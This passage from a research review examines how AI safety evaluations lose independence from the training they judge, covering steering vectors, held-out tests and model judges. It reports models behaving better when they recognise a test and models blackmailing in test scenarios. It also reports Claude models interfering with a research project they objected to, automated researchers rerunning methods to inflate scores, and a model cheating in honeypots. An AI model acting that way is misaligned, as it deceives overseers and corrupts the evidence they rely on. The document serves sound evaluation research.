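Here A describes how the system's state carries over from one step to the next, B describes the effect of the controller's actions, and R is the penalty on acting. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 in a one-dimensional system. With one dimension and B = R = 1, the multiplier is 1/(6A). For A = 0.1 it is 1.7, so the safe controller must be more sensitive to the task. For A = 0.25 it is 0.67, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, however, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

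They then trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's. The numbers are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Avoids banned zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
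| Customer records, language model | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

On the training tasks, the two language-model agents were about equally good at copying their teachers. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% for the agent with the safe teacher and by 7% for the other agent. A test that reused the training tasks would not have shown this difference.

The language-model result is weaker evidence than the drone result that the difficulty is inherent. The teacher, GPT-5.2, had the safety requirements in its prompt, while the student, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, apparently had to infer them from examples. All of these agents learned by imitation, so other kinds of training might do better. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. Teaching a model the reasons for a rule could conceivably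 do that, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Training until the tests pass

A developer can also weaken a test without training on its scenarios. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 (the report released with the model) described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model during training. A critic objected that if developers use the results to guide training and stop once the model passes, whatever they release is bound to pass. The final pass would then be weak evidence of good behaviour. A model could also pass because it recognised the tests and hid its aims, or because training had fixed its behaviour in the tested cases but not in similar ones.

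Some invented numbers illustrate the objection. Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, and that 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones pass a test. A pass then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 83%. Now suppose the developer retrains after every failure, and each round gives an unsound model a new 20% chance of passing without making it sound. Within five rounds, 67% of the unsound models will have passed, and a pass raises the chance of soundness only to 60%. If retraining often makes unsound models sound, the chance goes back up, so the dispute depends largely on how often it does.

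Members of the team behind the assessment replied that they had not offered it as proof of safety. They argued that the model was safe to release mainly because it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. They also said that:

- most of the assessment searched for new ways to make the model misbehave, instead of using a fixed set of questions
- they had left some behaviours largely alone, and had not trained against blackmail on near copies because they thought the fix would be too narrow
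- they had examined early snapshots and older models, where a deceptive model would probably have given itself away at some point
- they gave less weight to evaluations that had heavily influenced training, although they had no strict separation and saved no test for the end.

The second reply is strong for Claude 4, because the released Opus 4 failed this test badly, so Anthropic cannot have trained it until it passed. The reply does not cover Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic later trained on near copies of the test. The argument about early snapshots helps against deception, but not against a narrow fix, because a model with a narrow fix can pass without deceiving anyone. On the first point, one of the staff conceded that searching for new failures runs into the same problem. A developer could keep retraining until its best search methods found nothing.

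Searching for failures does at least produce new tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote new scenarios and found failures in models from several companies. In one scenario, some Claude models that no longer blackmail on the old test interfered with a research project they objected to, though they told the team what they had done. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to produce them, so selection works in the opposite direction here, and the failure rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

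### Climbing one benchmark or several

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) comes close to testing the dispute directly. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model, saw the score and tried again, for around 150 scored methods per type of failure. Claude never saw the test questions. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's result before training and a perfect result.

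When the score came from a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. The researchers repeated this with three teams, each using a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method's average change on the unseen measures was within 0.03 of zero. The methods still fit the benchmark even though its questions were hidden.

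The main experiments combined three to five scores per failure in a geometric mean, which drops to zero unless every score improves. The top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Some of those benchmarks were further from the source than others. The one for prompt injection tested an agent with tools instead of plain text, while the one for power seeking used new games from a collection already used in the score.

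Chen and colleagues also checked whether a better score meant better behaviour in an audit. In the audit, one model invents scenarios and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Method's rank on the benchmark score | Audit: deception | Audit: prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
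| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom to the middle of the score range brought large improvements in the audit, but moving from the middle to the top brought almost none. Both sides of the dispute can find support in this, since optimising against tests did improve behaviour, but the last gains in score brought little further improvement. The researchers caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle whether the benefit levels off.

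Some of the automated researchers also introduced selection bias by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those cases were reruns of this kind.

In the same project's most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using the audit as its target. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, and Anthropic describes the scores as nearly matching those of its production models. The audit was an independent check in the main experiments, but here it both guided the search and measured the result, so the near match is weaker evidence of how the two models would compare on a new test.

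### When the model recognises a test

A held-out test may use new scenarios, formats and behaviours but still resemble the training data because a model can tell that both are staged. Training on thousands of honeypots could teach a model to behave well whenever a situation looks staged. It would then pass other staged tests, however different their scenarios.

This concern applies to the honeypot results. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to give full results on an expanded version of the agentic misalignment test, because the model showed many clear signs of recognising all three types of scenario as tests. Sonnet 4.5 had shown the same signs. These are the two models that Anthropic had trained on near copies of the test scenarios. Anthropic has since reported perfect scores for every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards, but Haiku 4.5's score, at least, is poor evidence of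 how it would behave in real situations.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it recognises as tests and 20% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of test scenarios, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in real use, the rate there will be about 19%. Adding more test scenarios of the same kind would make the 2.9% estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to 19%.

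Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. A reader can't tell from the 43% whether the audit made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

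A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a honeypot in which the model could take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a whole benchmark of such honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate of the next-best model, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice calls the results tentative. The added line may also have partly reminded the model to behave well, so its belief that it was being tested may not explain the whole drop.

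Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *The Evaluative Other*, Gravity7's essay on how models respond to being judged, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that the effect depends on the purpose the model infers for the test. Gemini acted unethically more often when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. A developer therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that behaviour outside the test is always somewhat worse than the score.

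Despite good honeypot scores, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

Researchers could separate the test from the training by steering the model so that it no longer recognises tests, then measuring its behaviour again. The steering vector should come from a snapshot saved before the training under study. A vector taken from the finished model might also contain the good behaviour that the model had learned to show in tests, and removing it could create misconduct instead of revealing it. An earlier snapshot rules that out, but its vector may no longer match how the trained model represents tests. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much misconduct comes from merely disturbing the model. Researchers would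 also have to show that the vector controls recognition as well as detecting it, and the experiment on test-like prompts in Llama 3.1 found no clear effect of this kind.

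## What separation a credible claim needs

A researcher can make a credible claim without holding out everything. The claims in the table get broader from top to bottom, and each one also needs the tests in the rows above it.

| Claim | Test it needs | What a narrower test missed |
|---|---|---|
| It works on items like these | New items, with all settings chosen on other data | A prompt optimiser's gain of 38.8 points on its validation questions was 19.2 on new ones |
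| It works however it is asked | New phrasings and answer formats | The Llama 2 refusal vector changed answer letters but not free text |
| It changes the trait | New tasks, and a measure built independently of the source set | Personas shifted questionnaire answers as intended, but not the probabilities of realistic replies |
| It makes the model safer | Untrained behaviours, and checks for side effects | Training on near copies of a blackmail test did not improve a broader assessment |

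Side effects are hard to test because nobody can list in advance everything an intervention might change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used 17 datasets to look for them widely. They steered three models towards harmful answers, or away from hallucination or bias, and measured the change in everything else as

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

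Here P is the set of datasets outside the target behaviour and y is the score on each. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If four scores change by 10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 7.1.

Reasoning scores hardly moved, while social behaviours such as sycophancy were among the most affected. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. A researcher who checked only reasoning would have missed these changes. The entanglement measure counts improvements as entanglement, so readers need the separate scores too.

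### A procedure for one study

These steps are for a steering study, but most of them apply to any intervention.

1. Write down the claim, the tests it needs and the result that would count against it.
2. Split the data by topic or by generator (the person or model that wrote the items), not only by item. Gao and colleagues kept all NormBank questions about the same behaviour in the same setting together, so that near-duplicates could not fall on both sides of the split.
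3. Choose the layer, strength and stopping point on separate validation data. *LocUS* (2026) chooses its steering strength this way, and also splits the Wikipedia passages and exam questions it uses to check for side effects. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) repeats the whole choice over five random splits.
4. Lock the judge, including its model version, prompt and rubric, and check it against people. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite an audit of three AI systems that write medical notes. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.
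5. Include two baselines: random directions of the same length, and a prompt tuned on the same validation data. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares its interventions with matched random directions and gives confidence intervals for the damage each one does.
6. Run the final test once. If the result leads to another revision, those questions have become validation data.
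7. Report the gain on every test and the share retained, each with an interval.

The interval should account for similarities between questions. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against inflating the units of analysis. If researchers measure ten people twice and treat the results as 20 independent observations, the correlation needed for statistical significance falls from 0.63 to 0.44, even though there are still only ten people. Treating fifty questions on one topic as independent creates a similar problem. *How Far Can You Steer?* resamples individual questions to get its intervals, while Gao and colleagues resample whole groups of related questions, which is safer when a claim extends to new groups.

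### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher claims that a steering vector makes a model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to go along with a user's mistake. A language model has written 2,000 two-option questions, 50 on each of 40 topics. The researcher builds the vector from 700 questions on 20 of the topics and keeps the other 300 questions on those topics for the first test. The researcher reserves another eight topics for validation and the last 12 for later tests.

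The best of 100 combinations of layer and strength lowers the rate of sycophantic answers by 28 percentage points on the validation questions. The researcher fixes that setting and the judge, then runs the tests. The table gives the fall in the rate in percentage points, with invented 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test | Vector | Random directions | Prompt | Share retained by vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
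| New questions, old topics, two options | 30 [23, 37] | 1 | 22 | – |
| New topics, two options | 24 [17, 31] | 1 | 21 | 80% [51%, 109%] |
| New topics, free text, model judge | 12 [6, 18] | 0 | 18 | 40% [18%, 62%] |
| Reviewing a user's faulty draft, human judges | 4 [−2, 10] | 0 | 14 | 13% [−7%, 33%] |

The first row supports only a claim about two-option questions on the 20 original topics. The second row supports extending the claim to other topics, but with a smaller gain of 24 points. It also suggests that luck added a few points to the validation score. In free text, the vector keeps less than half of its original gain and the prompt does better than the vector, so the researcher can no longer recommend the vector for ordinary conversation.

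The last test shows no clear effect from the vector. The prompt changed the score by 14 points on the same test, so the test can detect an effect. Both the task and the scorer changed between the last two rows, so the researcher should also have people score a sample of the free-text answers to separate the effects of those two changes.

Finally, the researcher checks for side effects with questions where the user is right. Steering makes the model wrongly dispute the user 9 points more often, while the prompt raises that rate by 2 points. The original claim was that the vector makes the model less sycophantic. The tests support only the narrower claim that it makes the model contradict users more often, mainly in two-option questions, and sometimes when they are right.

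The intervals for the share retained come from a standard approximation. If the held-out gain has standard error SE_h, the source gain G_s has standard error SE_s, and r is their ratio, then

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1}{G_s}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_h^2 + r^2\,\mathrm{SE}_s^2}$$

This assumes that the errors in the two gains are independent and that the source gain is well above zero. In the second row, both gains have standard errors of 3.5 points, so the ratio has a standard error of 0.15. The interval runs from about half to slightly more than all of the original gain, so reporting only "80% retained" would greatly overstate the precision.

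Makin and Orban de Xivry point out another common mistake, which here would be concluding that the vector works less well on drafts because the free-text interval excludes zero and the draft-review interval does not. The researcher has to test the difference itself. It is 8 points, with an interval from about 0 to 16, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a real drop.

### Remedies from neuroscience

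To avoid circular analysis, Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend fixing the selection criteria in advance or using separate data for selection and testing, and both apply directly to steering. They also suggest asking for a simulation to show that noise and the selection procedure could not have produced the result. For steering, the researcher could run the same search on random directions as on the real vector. If the best of 100 settings for a random direction typically lowers sycophancy by 6 points on the validation questions, a 6-point reduction from the real vector on those questions is no evidence that the vector works.

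Selecting on the average of both conditions, as Bowman and colleagues advise, suits some choices in a steering study. Suppose the researcher wants to keep only questions on which the model is often sycophantic. If the unsteered answers alone decide this, some questions will get in because of unlucky answers, and they will tend to look better on the next measurement even if steering does nothing. The pooled average of all the answers, steered and unsteered, avoids this. Let m₁ be the average of n₁ steered answers to a question and m₂ the average of n₂ unsteered ones, where each answer has independent noise with variance σ². If steering has no effect, then

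$$\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{n_1 m_1 + n_2 m_2}{n_1+n_2},\; m_1 - m_2\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 - \sigma^2}{n_1+n_2} = 0$$

This holds only if every answer counts equally. Bowman and colleagues show that taking the simple average of m₁ and m₂ inflates false positives when the two conditions have different numbers of measurements.

A researcher can't use this method to choose the steering layer. The unsteered answers are the same whichever layer the researcher steers, so the layer with the highest pooled average is the one with the highest steered score. Choosing a layer by its steering effect still requires separate data.

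All these remedies deal with noise, and leave any inflation from a shared format or judge in place.

### Judges that help choose the change

Abou Mrad and colleagues apply a similar argument to judges in medicine. They argue that if a team tries several prompts and keeps the one a judge scores highest, the judge has become part of the intervention, even if nobody retrains the model. Their example is an AI scribe that omits a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions, the team may choose a prompt that improves the scores but makes such omissions more common. The risk is realistic, because judges of eight designs were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed.

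They therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. The first must show that the judge detects important errors, because high overall agreement with clinicians can hide missed ones. If clinicians judge 5 of 100 notes unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every unsafe note. The second must show that the changed system is better than the one it would replace, on sealed cases that nobody used in development. Assessors should have had no part in developing the judge or choosing the change, and should not know which system wrote each note.

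An experiment by Afrasyab, which Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, shows why this second kind of evidence matters. A new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Changing the judge showed that the size of the gain was uncertain, but detecting the loss in diagnoses required a separate measure.

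In the invented sycophancy study, the researcher did not use the model judge to choose the layer or strength, so the judge's free-text scores were independent of that choice. If the researcher had used the judge to choose the strength, any claim about free text would need support from the human marks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their requirements as proposals and say researchers still need to test whether these requirements are feasible and useful.

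### How held-out sets wear out

A held-out set loses its independence as its results begin to guide new attempts. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways this kind of search can accept a false improvement. Choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky ones. Testing in many rounds gives more chances for an error. If later candidates are based on earlier results, they can fit the test set itself. Fresh data in every round would remove only the third problem.

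Their method, REUSE, tells the search only whether it accepted a change, not the scores, and demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. If t is the round, p the number of changes accepted so far, K the number of candidates per round and α the error rate allowed for the whole search, each comparison gets an error allowance of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

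With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance is 1 in 640 in the first round. By round 20, after two accepted changes, it is about 1 in 9 billion. By then, the test set can still confirm large improvements but is much less useful for detecting small ones. In experiments with 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were false improvements, compared with none for REUSE. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

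In ordinary research, reusing test data often does less harm than it could in theory. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and language models and compared choosing the best of 30 settings on validation data with choosing it on the test data. Tuning on the test data inflated the scores, but the effect was often small compared with other sources of noise. The ranking of models barely changed if all of them had the same advantage.

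That result gives limited reassurance about steering. Many steering papers tune the vector much more than the prompt they compare it with, and Fregonara and colleagues consider a comparison unfair if only one side was tuned on the test. The datasets behind the result also had 2,767 to 60,000 examples. Like the image benchmarks of Recht and colleagues, they were far larger than the datasets in most steering studies.

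Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest why reuse can be harmless. They had AI agents search for better models across eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. Successful strategies were also simple enough that, in many cases, a fresh agent could reproduce the result from a description of 32 tokens. A search that needs so little information from the test set has little opportunity to fit its quirks. If the feedback could have led to at most M different models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the accuracy of every one of them is at most

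$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of test examples. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues' version of this bound is about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 50 examples, the same calculation gives 24 and 47 points. Actual errors would usually be smaller, but a test of that size guarantees very little once researchers start to reuse it.

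The agents' instructions also mattered. When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never seen.

### Objections to strict separation

No test is fully independent of the intervention. Even judges from different companies can share errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which model judges agreed more with one another than with physicians. But a test can still rule out specific explanations. A free-text test rules out the explanation that a vector works only on answer letters, even if the same company built both the test and the vector. Researchers should therefore state which parts of the instrument the test shares with the intervention, and limit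 their claims to what the other parts support.

A distant test may also measure a different behaviour. If a vector reduces agreement with mistaken claims but does not change how a model reviews documents, it may still do what its maker intended. This is a serious objection to relying on a single distant test. A series of tests, each differing as little as possible from the one before and the last with a positive control, shows where the effect fades. Researchers also need to decide before testing whether the claim covers document review, because otherwise they can dismiss any failure by saying the test measured something else.

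Separation also costs money. *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses 50 two-option questions and 32 open-ended ones in each of its validation and test splits, in line with earlier work. If the effect has a standard deviation of 50 points across questions, a sample of 50 questions gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 14 points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 3 points would take almost 1,100 questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes better use of a small pool by splitting it repeatedly, so that different questions guide the selection and test the result in each round. This reduces the number of questions needed, but the test still covers only the formats and tasks already in the pool.

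Not every change needs the most demanding test. Abou Mrad and colleagues would accept a blinded comparison and a monitored release for a narrow, low-risk change, but ask for a trial in real use if a change is broad, risky and hard to reverse. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes similar advice from its French counterpart, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision the evidence will inform. In the invented study, the less demanding free-text test would have been enough to reject the vector for a chat product, because the prompt already did better.

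Developers might benefit more from spending the money on broader training. Better-chosen training data did help in the unlearning and blackmail experiments, but researchers could see this only because they had kept some tests separate.

A developer can test on held-out formats and still use every format in the final intervention by rotating which one is held out. With six formats, this means building six steering vectors, each from five formats, and testing each on the one left out. The final vector can then use all six. The six results estimate how well it would do in a seventh format of a similar kind, though they may not predict its effect in a long task with tools. Rotation requires building the intervention several times, which takes little compute for a steering vector but could be prohibitive for training a large model.

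### Established practice and proposals

Published guidance for third-party evaluators covers some of this separation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends three separate sets of items: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the data for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result only. It also recommends checking model judges against people. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and with 50 questions they would leave only 10 to 15 for the final test. The guidance is mainly for tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, so it does not cover most claims about refusal, sycophancy or alignment.

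OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases the evaluation set-up on the claim being made instead of on the data split. It recommends different set-ups for measuring a model's best performance, comparing models and testing safeguards against attack. OpenAI also prefers private or newly written tasks, so that models won't have seen the answers. Like NAAIMES, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

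The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking a developer's own tests and applying independent methods. An outside team that reruns a developer's two-option questions can catch coding errors and lucky results, but it would reproduce any score inflation caused by the format. The Forum describes what its members do or are considering, and says that technical standards do not yet exist. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, also says that consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge.

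*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for researchers to register their tests and decision rules publicly in advance, and for independent bodies to keep held-out data under controlled access. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a public plan and a statement of the intended claim in its reporting checklist. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

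*NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports on a new programme that independently tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. The programme's first tests cover image analysis, so it doesn't yet address interventions on behaviour.

| Standard | Status |
|---|---|
| New items in the final test | Established |
| Settings chosen on separate data | Established as a rule, though some researchers still tune on the test |
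| Random-direction controls | Common in recent steering research, but not universal |
| Judge checked against people | Recommended, but often omitted |
| Splits by topic or generator | Some studies split by topic or related group |
| New formats and tasks for broad claims | Growing practice, without an agreed minimum |
| Plans registered in advance | Proposal, rare in AI safety |
| Sealed tests held by an independent body | Early programmes and proposals |
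| Share retained, with an interval | Proposal |
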